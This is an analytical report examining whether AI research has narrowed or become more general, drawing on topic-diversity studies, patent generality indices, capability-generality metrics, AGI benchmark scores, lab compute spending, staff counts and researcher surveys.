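In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022, first posted in 2020) tested whether AI researchers were concentrating on fewer ideas. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020, so their study describes the field before ChatGPT. They selected the papers filed under four AI categories, then used the typical vocabulary of those papers to find AI work filed under other subjects. A topic model grouped the words of the abstracts into 750 topics, and they discarded 193, mostly because those topics consisted of generic academic phrases.

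They measured the diversity of the remaining topics in three ways:

- Balance is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics.
- Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each one has. Two topics count as close if they often occur in the same paper.
- Rao–Stirling diversity combines the two. For every pair of topics, it multiplies their shares by the distance between them, then adds up the results. A field split evenly between two similar topics scores low, and one split evenly between two very different topics scores high.

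Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread into new areas, then stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off too, but at different times. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, another topic model, and a sample with equal numbers of papers from each year, and again found a rise followed by stagnation, with a decline in some versions. The evidence that the field had stopped broadening is stronger than the evidence that it had narrowed.

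Companies seemed to work on a narrower range of topics than universities. In random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, the papers involving companies were less diverse on every measure. Companies published relatively more on advertising, recommendation systems and graphics chips, and universities more on medical scans, epidemics and law. A comparison of 188 organisations, adjusted for how much each one published, gave weaker evidence. The estimated effect of being a company on diversity was negative in 15 of 18 versions, but more than twice its standard error in only five.

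The organisations with the narrowest research included Google, Microsoft, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Klinger and colleagues advised caution about this ranking because the margins of error for most organisations were very wide. They suspected that companies were influencing the elite universities, which collaborated with them most often. Papers involving companies also averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for other papers. But these findings don't show that companies caused other researchers to change subject.

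A newer study, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026), partly supports this. They sorted 494,311 papers published in AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every topic has the same share and close to 1 if one topic has nearly everything. The coefficient fell until about 2012 and then rose. They thought the rise might be due to the growing dominance of deep learning.

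Both studies found that the broadening had ended by the late 2010s, but they disagree about 2012 to 2017, perhaps because they used different collections of papers. About 94% of the AI papers in the preprint collection were from after 2012, and some of the apparent broadening may have come from new groups of researchers starting to use the site. Zhou and colleagues' collection included many conferences and journals that were publishing well before 2012.

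There is less evidence from after ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much the vocabulary of papers differed within each discipline. Physics and mathematics stayed about as diverse, while the paper describes computer science as coalescing around areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Health and life sciences seemed to lose diversity rapidly after 2022, but much of the loss disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. Papers had become more alike in format, which can look like a narrowing of topics in this kind of measurement.

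The result also depends on how finely we divide the topics. At ACL, a natural language processing conference, Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on older, task-specific topics stagnated after 2022 while LLM papers multiplied. But new topics appeared within LLM research from 2024, such as models that look up documents before answering. Suppose 50 of a conference's 100 papers are about LLMs and five other topics have 10 papers each. The conference looks concentrated if we count LLMs as one topic, but perfectly balanced if we divide them into five topics of 10 papers each.

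### Fewer ideas, more tasks

A field can study fewer ideas while each of its systems handles more tasks. Imagine twenty research groups, each with its own method for a different task, such as translation, speech recognition or summarising. Ten years later, all twenty groups are studying the same kind of neural network, and each group's system can do all twenty tasks.

Something like this happened with the transformer, which spread from translation to most language tasks and then to images. The range of ideas can therefore narrow while the share of research on general-purpose models grows, and that growth may partly cause the narrowing.

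The narrowing is an efficient route towards general AI if researchers have settled on the right idea. Otherwise, the missing idea may be one that few people still work on, as neural networks once were. Klinger and colleagues favour continuing work on alternatives, partly because new methods often combine old ones, as AlphaGo did with deep learning and a traditional method of searching through possible moves. But they accept that some diversity may be useless, because it comes from researchers who lack the skills or computers to adopt a better method.

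### Breadth of use

Economists are more interested in how widely people use a technology. They often measure this with patents, because a patent cites earlier patents that it builds on, and patent offices assign each one to technology classes. If many different classes cite an invention, it is presumably useful for many different things. The generality index turns this into a number:

generality = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of citations from each class)

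Suppose 80% of an invention's citations come from computing, 10% from medicine and 10% from transport. The index is 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34. If four classes supply 25% each, the index is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. The index is the probability that two citations picked at random come from different classes, if you put the first one back before picking again. With one class it is 0, and with more classes it can get closer to 1 but never reach it.

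In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (2022), Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues calculated the index for American AI patents granted between 1990 and 2019, leaving out citations from within a patent's own class. They identified AI patents in four ways, which produced sets of 67,187 to 595,047 patents. Of the patents picked by at least one method, fewer than 2% were picked by all four. Using the broadest technology classes, the smallest set, found by keyword, had an index of 0.76, and the largest, found by a machine-learning classifier, had 0.68. With the finest classes in the study, all four sets scored at least 0.93, although the patents and citations were the same.

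Patents of all kinds, taken together, scored higher than any of the AI sets, but this doesn't show that AI inventions are unusually narrow, because the index describes the whole group and not each patent. A group of three patents, one cited only by chemists, another only by weavers and a third only by builders, would score 0.67 even though each patent had a single use. When Hötte and colleagues counted the citing classes for each patent separately, they found that AI patents were cited by more classes than the average patent. The same mistake is possible with research, since many narrow projects on different subjects make a broad field.

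A technology with very broad uses is often called a "general purpose technology". Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, give the usual three criteria: it has uses across many sectors, it leads to further inventions in those sectors, and it is itself improving rapidly. Their example is the electric motor, which changed factories, farming, shops and house-building. Nobody thinks an electric motor is intelligent. (Economists abbreviate the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT.)

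Deep learning could meet all three criteria even if every system built with it were narrow. One company might use it to find drug candidates and another to inspect welds, and neither program could do the other's job. Cockburn and colleagues thought in 2018 that deep learning might be especially important because it could change how people invent things. They compared it to the hybridisation of corn, a method breeders could use to create many new varieties. Conversely, a generally intelligent machine that could do everything a person can would not be a general purpose technology if its makers kept it locked in a laboratory. Patent citations are therefore some evidence of a method's contribution, because they show which methods other inventors found useful, but not evidence that a system is general.

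### Breadth of tested ability

The most direct way to measure breadth is to test what a system can do. An average score is not enough, because a system can get the same average by doing moderately well at every task or by excelling at half of them and failing the rest. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring capability and generality separately.

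Their method needs a difficulty rating for every problem. One can then plot the system's success rate at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under that curve. Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a step, with success on everything up to some difficulty and failure on everything harder:

spread = √(2M − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

M is the area under a second curve, which plots the success rate multiplied by the difficulty. It is larger when more of a system's successes are on hard problems. Generality also has a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1.

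For example, three imaginary systems each take a test with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each gets half the problems right.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

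The middle system might be a specialist that can solve any algebra problem but no geometry problems. The first is fully general, even though it can't do anything hard. By this definition, a household assistant that could do every easy chore but no difficult ones would be more general than a brilliant mathematician who couldn't cook a simple meal.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to continue or complete series of letters. Two simple programs based on regular steps through the alphabet were very capable, but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed this pattern but failed on easy ones that didn't. In a test of recognising distorted pictures, humans and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest images, and none of the six neural networks did.

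In two tests of people, the more capable did not tend to be more specialised. Among 496 people solving mazes, capability and generality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). Among people doing the letter series, the correlation was 0.36, so the more capable were, if anything, more general.

The measure has two weaknesses for classifying research. First, the result depends on how one rates difficulty. Among 419 programs that identified species of iris, a type of decision tree ranked as the most general under one rating, and a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, ranked highest under another. Second, "general" only means even performance within the test. On one benchmark of simple learning problems, basic trial-and-error programs came out as more general than humans, though nobody would call them generally intelligent. A measure of general AI therefore needs a test that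 covers a wide range of abilities.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to specify such a range. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 in total counts as AGI.

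| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored points in nine domains and GPT-4 in six, so GPT-5 was broader as well as better. Of its 30 extra points, 17 came from reasoning, vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had no ability, and 11 came from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where GPT-4 already had some. Neither score applies to the newest models.

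Hendrycks and colleagues weight every domain equally to emphasise breadth, and the total depends on that choice. If storing long-term memories counted for 30 points and the other domains shrank in proportion, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 44. The researchers recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system could score 90 and still be limited by having no long-term memory. Their tests also leave out physical skills, use only English examples, and rely partly on the marker's judgement.

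"A Definition of AGI" warns that a system can use a strength to hide a weakness, which creates an illusion of generality. For example, a model that can't form new memories may reread an enormous amount of text each time, and one that misremembers facts may look them up with a search engine. The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues takes nearly the opposite approach and tests the whole system, including its built-in tools. DeepMind's rule might be more useful for forecasting which jobs AI can do, while the stricter rule is more informative about what researchers still have to invent.

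Burnell and colleagues also think that earlier tests, including this one, are too narrow and that their comparisons with people are too weak. They propose giving an AI system several kinds of task for each of their ten faculties, with questions its developers have never seen and an independent group to check the results. A comparison group of adults would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it beat.

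Most people would not beat the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would (0.5¹⁰). They are related, so the real proportion would be higher. Nobody can yet apply the framework in full, because attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition lack good tests. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems.

### Which datasets researchers use

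These tests measure systems, and a handful of companies build the ones that score highest. To learn what most researchers work on, we can look at the datasets they use in their experiments. Bernard Koch and colleagues did this in 2021 with records from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their datasets. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on the same task increasingly used the same few datasets, many of which had been made for some other task. Twelve institutions created the datasets that accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

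In 2022 Simon Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. Many had never been widely used, and on many others the best systems soon approached the maximum score. The number of available benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how many things researchers test.

Research that concentrates on a few datasets can still test many abilities. A hundred papers that all use MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, test knowledge of law, medicine, physics and much else. A hundred that use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, rely just as heavily on one dataset but mostly test whether a system can recognise objects. A useful count would have to record what each dataset tests.

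### Counting the abilities each paper tests

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many abilities each paper tests across AI research as a whole, but one could be made from a random sample of papers and an existing list of abilities, such as the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*. Two people would independently mark every ability for which a paper's experiments give a separate result. They would count only abilities tested in the same trained system, so a paper presenting one program for speech and another for chess wouldn't be counted as broad. The result would be a distribution, for example 70% of papers testing one ability, 20% testing two or three, and 10% testing more.

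Abilities have to be counted separately for each paper. If a hundred papers each tested one ability, with ten papers for each of ten abilities, the generality index for the whole collection would be 0.90, even though no paper tested a broad system.

This method gives some odd results for the four imaginary papers from the start of the report. The tumour detection paper tests only vision. The legal benchmark paper probably tests reading, knowledge and reasoning. The paper on faster LLMs might score highest, because checking that the faster model was still as good would involve a standard set of tests, which could cover mathematics as well as those three abilities. The cognitive architecture paper, the only one of the four that aims at general intelligence, might score one, for planning how to stack blocks.

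A narrow experiment can also reveal a general method. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, but it would score only one or two for breadth. This problem makes the score unsuitable for measuring contributions to general AI, but it is less serious for counting how many researchers study broad systems. For that purpose the low score is correct, because the system was narrow in 2017.

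The opposite problem, that a system can pass a broad set of tests through narrow training, is harder to deal with. Developers who know which ten abilities will be tested can train for each one separately, and the system may then fail at an eleventh. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests, and suggest rewording the questions or using similar but different ones. These changes catch memorised answers, but not a system that has learned ten separate skills and nothing else. People coding papers could record whether the system did well at anything its developers had not trained it for, although many papers don't describe the training in enough detail to tell. Tests of integration, described earlier, would still be needed to show that the abilities work together, even if a system had a high count.

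Finally, some abilities take much less time and work to test than others. A team with an LLM can add a test of history or algebra in an afternoon, while a robotics team may need months to build and run an experiment on one more skill. Language research would look broader than robotics partly for this reason, so it would be safer to compare papers within each field, or the same field in different years. Even then, the number of abilities tested could rise only because testing had become easier.

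## Money, staff and computing power

Budgets, payrolls and computing bills show the effort behind research better than counts of papers do, but they are harder to obtain. Governments rarely sort their grants by how general the research is, and AI laboratories published almost nothing about their spending until a few began selling shares to the public in 2026.

### An estimate from 2014

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a rough estimate of the field's size by Jonah Sinick and a colleague. They wanted it partly for forecasting. People often measured AI's achievements per calendar year, which treats a year of work by ten people the same as a year of work by a thousand. Sinick and his colleague preferred to measure funding, computing power and "quality-adjusted researcher-years", which give more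 weight to better research. They also wanted to know whether a few funders paid for most of the work, because those funders would be the ones to persuade about long-term risks.

They compared AI with computer science as a whole, mostly using Microsoft Academic Search, a database that has since closed. They did not get as far as adjusting for quality.

| Measure | AI alone, as a share of computer science | AI plus language, machine learning and vision |
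|---|---|---|
| Publications, 2005–2010 | 10% | 20% |
| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Leading conferences | 10% | 16% |
| Organisations | 63% | 192% |

From these and a few other figures, Sinick and the co-author concluded that AI was about 10% of computer science. They used ratios because a database that misses a third of all computer science papers probably misses about a third of the AI papers too, so the ratio may be right even if both totals are wrong. This doesn't always work. The last row of the table shows nearly twice as many organisations for AI as for computer science, which is impossible because AI is part of computer science. They called that result a puzzle and gave it little weight.

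To judge quality, they looked at the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. By their count, six of 46 awards (13%) had gone to AI research, although their own list has seven. That share is close enough to 10% to suggest that AI research was about as good as the rest of computer science, but six or seven prizes are too few to show much.

Their funding estimate also relied on a guess. In 2011 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had $636 million for computer science, of which $169 million went to its Information and Intelligent Systems division. Of the division's three programmes, Robust Intelligence was the closest to AI. The researchers didn't know how the division split its money, so they assumed each programme got a third. That gave Robust Intelligence about $56 million, or 9% of the NSF's computer science funding.

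The 9% figure assumes that the division's money was split equally, so it is only limited independent support for the 10% estimate. The figure would have been under 7% if Robust Intelligence had received a quarter of the money, and about 13% if it had received half. The calculation also left out the American military, companies and every other country.

Neither figure separates general from narrow research. The 10% was AI's share of computer science, and the $56 million paid for AI of many kinds. The NSF has described Robust Intelligence as supporting research on systems that sense, learn, reason, communicate and act, but a project could qualify by working on just one of those abilities, such as recognising faces or parsing sentences.

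The choice of unit also affected how fast the field seemed to grow. The number of AI publications grew by about 50% every five years between 1995 and 2010, or about 3.4-fold in all. The NSF division's budget grew 6.3-fold between 1996 and 2011. Inflation explains part of the difference, but a forecaster who measured effort in dollars would still have seen faster growth than one who counted papers.

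### Public grants

The National AI Research Institutes are the largest AI research programme that the US government funds. The NSF leads the programme and gives each institute up to $20 million over five years, sometimes with money from other agencies or companies. By 2024 there were 27 institutes, with about $500 million in total funding.

Going by their titles, five of the 27 institutes work on farming and food, and five on education. Others study weather, molecules, computer networks, cybersecurity and astronomy. Only two have titles about machine learning or intelligence in general: the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning, led by the University of Texas at Austin, and the Institute for Artificial and Natural Intelligence, led by Columbia University. The institutes receive similar amounts, so these two have roughly 7% of the money.

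The institutes' titles are a poor guide to the systems they study. An institute that builds classroom assistants may spend most of its time on LLMs, work that would count as general by the object criterion. The NSF also expects every institute to advance AI as well as solve a practical problem, so a farming institute could invent a method that people later use in many other fields. The 7% is best read as the share of institutes whose declared subject is general. The share whose research involves general-purpose models could be several times higher.

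Spending figures for a single year can also mislead. Federal spending on the institutes fell 42%, from $118.5 million in the 2023 budget year to $69 million in 2024, although the programme gained two institutes in 2024. An agency may pay for several years of a grant at once, so the drop doesn't mean that the institutes did 42% less research.

Wider public budgets are harder to divide by generality. American agencies report their AI research spending to a coordinating office, whose totals are broken down by agency but not by the kind of system being built. The European Commission puts about €1 billion a year into AI through its research and digital programmes. One of its initiatives, GenAI4EU, has a budget of roughly €700 million for generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or video). The systems it funds are mostly general, but much of the money is for applying them in fields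 such as health, robotics and manufacturing.

In 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated that the Chinese government had spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. With the total this uncertain, it makes little sense to look for the precise share that went to general or integrated capabilities.

A better method would be to classify grant descriptions the same way as papers. The NSF publishes a short description and the amount of every grant it awards, so a researcher could calculate what share of the grants, and of the money, goes to research on general capabilities.

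Scientists write grant descriptions before they know the results, so they describe what they plan to do, whereas the aim stated in a paper may have been fitted to the findings afterwards. But applicants also write grant descriptions to win money. The NSF judges proposals partly on their benefits to society, so a mathematician with a new theory of learning has good reason to mention uses in hospitals. Anyone classifying grants by aim would have to decide whether such uses were the purpose of the research or were included to satisfy reviewers.

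### Private investment

Private investors put far more money into AI than any of these grant programmes do. Generative AI took nearly half of all private AI funding in 2025, according to *The 2026 AI Index Report*, the annual compendium of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. ai2roi's summary of the report, *AI to ROI Reports & Data*, gives the amounts as $170.9 billion out of $344.7 billion.

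Generative AI's share of private AI investment grew quickly in 2025. Total private AI investment rose by 127.5% that year, according to Stanford HAI, while investment in generative AI rose by more than 200%. Generative AI's share must therefore have been less than 38% in 2024.

"Generative AI" is a rough stand-in for general-purpose models. It includes a company whose model only composes music, and can include a company with no model of its own that sells lawyers a product built on someone else's. It can also leave out a start-up that trains a general-purpose model for robots, which might be counted under robotics instead. The published totals don't show whether the category overcounts or undercounts overall.

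A few deals can also change the share a lot. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That round was equal to 38% of all private investment in generative AI in 2025.

The money a company has raised from investors can far exceed what it has spent on research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. By either figure, most of the money was unspent, and counting it as research would credit Anthropic with work that nobody had done.

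Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, another summary of the Stanford report, puts private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But the report warns that these statistics may be inaccurate, and estimates that Chinese state funds have put about $184 billion into AI companies since 2000. That averages about $7 billion a year, more than half of China's private total for 2025. A worldwide share based only on private investment would therefore leave out much of China's funding.

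### Why capital spending is not research spending

The biggest numbers in news about AI usually refer to capital spending, which is money spent on long-lasting things such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. This total is not the amount they spend on AI research.

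A data centre can serve customers as well as researchers. The same building may run a bank's payroll, recommend videos and answer chatbot users' questions. Some of Amazon's capital spending pays for warehouses rather than computing. Capital spending also leaves out researchers' salaries, and it covers equipment that companies will use long after 2026.

A laboratory can also do a great deal of research with little capital spending if it rents its computers. Tully found in Anthropic's filing that the company's capital spending was $482 million in the first half of 2026, but that it spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter alone. Much of that money went to cloud companies, which had bought the chips. Adding Anthropic's computing bill to Amazon's capital spending would therefore count some of the same machines twice.

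Anthropic has begun to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres that other companies run. Its capital spending will therefore rise, perhaps by a lot, even if its researchers' work doesn't change.

Promised spending is no better as a measure. Press reports on Anthropic's IPO filing put the company's commitments at $630 billion (Tully), roughly $800 billion (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*) and $900.9 billion (Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). The reports add up different sets of contracts, some of which run until 2036. Anthropic will use the contracted computing power for both research and serving customers.

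### What laboratories spend on research

Computing is the largest expense at companies that train general-purpose models. Some of it is for running finished models for customers (inference). The rest is for research and development (R&D), which includes experiments and the final training run that produces a released model.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, using figures that OpenAI had shown to investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, so Epoch assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion, which brought the total for R&D, including training, to about $5 billion. The figures date from September 2024, include a projection for the last quarter, and probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own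 products.

Epoch AI also compiled figures for Anthropic and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Tom's Hardware used Anthropic's filing to calculate how the company divided its spending in the first half of 2026. The percentages below exclude salaries and other costs.

| Company and period | R&D computing | Serving customers | R&D share of computing |
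|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $2.4 billion | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

All five companies and periods show more computing for research than for customers. That is surprising in Anthropic's case, because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to meet demand, so it might have spent more on customers if it could. (Up to $640 million also went on free access to Claude, which is why the shares in that row don't add up to 100%.)

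The two Anthropic rows are not strictly comparable. The 2025 figures come from press reports, from which Epoch AI estimated total expenses of $9.7 billion. The company's filing later showed revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so its costs were about $12.7 billion. Epoch had started from a projected loss that excludes depreciation, which may explain part of the gap. The 2026 R&D figure includes all of Anthropic's own use of Claude, even for tasks that aren't research, such as checking a contract.

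In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at an annual rate of nearly $12 billion on computing for R&D, well over a hundred times the roughly $100 million a year that the 27 National AI Research Institutes together receive in public grants. This comparison exaggerates the difference in human effort, since much of the institutes' money pays for people.

OpenAI is bigger still, with costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relies on press reports of OpenAI's accounts. OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Neither total shows how much is for research.

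### Experiments and final training runs

Forecasts that project from training computation mostly use estimates for individual released models. Those estimates capture only a small part of what laboratories spend on R&D. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of the R&D computing budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic training data, and training models that the companies never released.

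For most models, Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final run. They started with the number of arithmetic operations that the run needed and used this formula:

cost = operations / (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's top speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu allowed utilisation to vary from about 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3, which would put the cost of the same run anywhere from about $12 million to about $56 million. Their percentages therefore have wide margins of error, though nothing suggests that final runs took most of the budget at any of the three companies.

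They also warn that final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Companies keep chips busy during a final run, but chips often stand idle during experiments while researchers fix a fault or wait for a result.

Companies that are behind might spend relatively less on experiments, because they can copy what the leaders have found. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

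Counting all R&D spending at a company like MiniMax as general research would overstate how much general research the company does, because some of the money goes to fairly narrow systems. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 cost about $18 million to train, roughly 40% of what the company spent on final training runs for its 2025 models. Hailuo 02 can make videos of almost anything, but it doesn't write code or answer legal questions, so whether it counts as general depends on whether generality means range of subjects or range of tasks.

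### Estimating general research from a computing budget

This example uses invented numbers to show how these shares could produce an estimate for a mixed group of companies. Suppose the group spends $10 billion a year on computing, 20% to 60% of that is for research, and 50% to 95% of the research concerns general-purpose models.

- Low estimate: $10 billion × 0.20 × 0.50 = $1.0 billion
- High estimate: $10 billion × 0.60 × 0.95 = $5.7 billion

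The high estimate is 5.7 times the low one. The research share is uncertain by a factor of three (0.60 / 0.20) and the general share by a factor of 1.9 (0.95 / 0.50), so better information about the split between research and customers would narrow the range most.

The companies in the table above all had research shares of 60% or more, at or beyond the top of the invented range. They are unusual because they exist to develop models. The share would be much lower if the group also included banks, shops and advertising companies that use AI every day but do little research on it.

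General-purpose research takes between 10% and 57% of the group's total computing, and between 50% and 95% of its research computing. The second range, not the first, is the relevant one for how much of AI research is general. The division of computing between research and customers matters only for the amount in dollars.

That is true as long as we know the general share of research directly. If we only know how much computing each company has, the division matters again. Suppose that laboratories working on general-purpose models have $6 billion of computing and use 70% of it for research, while companies working on narrow AI have $4 billion and use 10% for research. The laboratories then do $4.2 billion of research and the others $0.4 billion, so the general share of research is 91%, although the laboratories have only 60% of the computing. If the actual difference between the two groups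 is similar, using each company's total computing would badly understate the general share.

Computing power is a poor measure of theoretical work. A theory that shows why a large experiment is unnecessary would even lower the share of computing power used for general research.

### Counting staff

In 2014, Sinick and a co-author tried to count AI researchers for MIRI. They found 26,700 computer and information researchers in the United States, about 7,000 members of one professional society for AI-related work and just over 1,000 in another, but admitted that the figures did not form a coherent picture. Society members may be a small and unrepresentative part of the field.

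Headcounts at companies are only slightly easier to measure. Mint reported that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the previous 12 months. Dividing Anthropic's revenue by that figure gives an average of about 3,000 employees if the 12 months ended in June 2026, or about 5,300 if they ended in September. Both estimates include lawyers, accountants and sales staff, so the number of researchers must be smaller.

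A count of people also doesn't show how much equipment each person has. In the figures Epoch AI compiled, MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D computing as on its entire staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much. A professor and two graduate students with a few chips count as three people, as do three people at Z.ai, so even an accurate count treats very different amounts of research as equal.

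### AI systems as research labour

Headcounts become less informative as AI systems do more of the research. Two laboratories with 100 researchers each have the same headcount, even if one also runs thousands of AI agents that write code and carry out experiments. MIRI's quality-adjusted researcher-years would now have to account for work done by AI systems too.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint, Anthropic also reported in its share-sale filing that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

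These numbers have several limitations. Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. People still supervised that work. The figures about code come from a document meant to interest investors. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research, because a longer program isn't necessarily better and an agent may rewrite an experiment several times before it works.

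A 45-fold increase in code doesn't make research 45 times faster, even if all the code is useful. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code, and AI makes that part 45 times faster. In a project that used to take her 100 hours, the coding drops from 40 hours to less than one. Reading results, choosing what to try next and waiting for chips to become free still take 60 hours. The project now takes about 61 hours, so she gets through about 1.6 times as much research as before.

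The 26% is also hard to convert into extra research, because it would be the same whether Claude's work adds to what people do or replaces some of it. If people still do as much as they did before, the total is 35% higher than it would be without Claude (1 / 0.74 = 1.35). If Claude has only taken over jobs that people used to do, and those people now spend more time checking its work, the total might not have grown at all.

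Spending on computing includes some of this AI labour, because the cost of running Claude inside Anthropic appears in the R&D figures. But it is then hard to separate the cost of the researcher from the cost of the experiment. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, projects that by 2027 a leading company will use 5–10% of its computing to run the AIs that do its research, and 35% for their experiments. The forecast illustrates how even a large AI workforce could take up a small part of a computing budget.

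AI labour probably increases the share of research effort aimed at general capabilities, at least for now, because the laboratories that build the most capable models also use them to build the next ones. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this the core of its business plan. Some AI labour goes to narrow research instead. When a university team pays for Claude to help design a tumour detector, Claude is doing narrow AI research, although the work appears in Anthropic's accounts as serving a customer. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much research of this kind their customers are doing.

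## What researchers say the field should aim at

Budgets and payrolls don't show what researchers are trying to achieve, so several groups have surveyed them. Most of the survey questions were about something other than whether the field is heading for general AI, though journalists often quote the surveys as evidence about that.

### The AAAI survey

The best-known figures come from the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report that AAAI (2025) published in March. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked on chapters about 17 topics from summer 2024 to spring 2025. AAAI also invited its whole community to answer questions on those topics, and 475 people responded. About 20% were students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a company's research group. Just over half were in North America.

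*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the results on AGI. Of those who answered, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. And 77% put "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", which the other 23% preferred.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the 76% as a share of all 475 participants. That is probably wrong, because participants chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical bodies). If the share answering the AGI questions was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the sceptical 76% were about 110 to 200 people.

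People also tended to answer on topics close to their own work, and AAAI warns readers about this self-selection. Of those who answered the embodied AI questions, 74% said the topic was at least somewhat relevant to their research, and 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. Those who agreed made up only 23% of all participants, and the views of those who didn't answer these questions are unknown.

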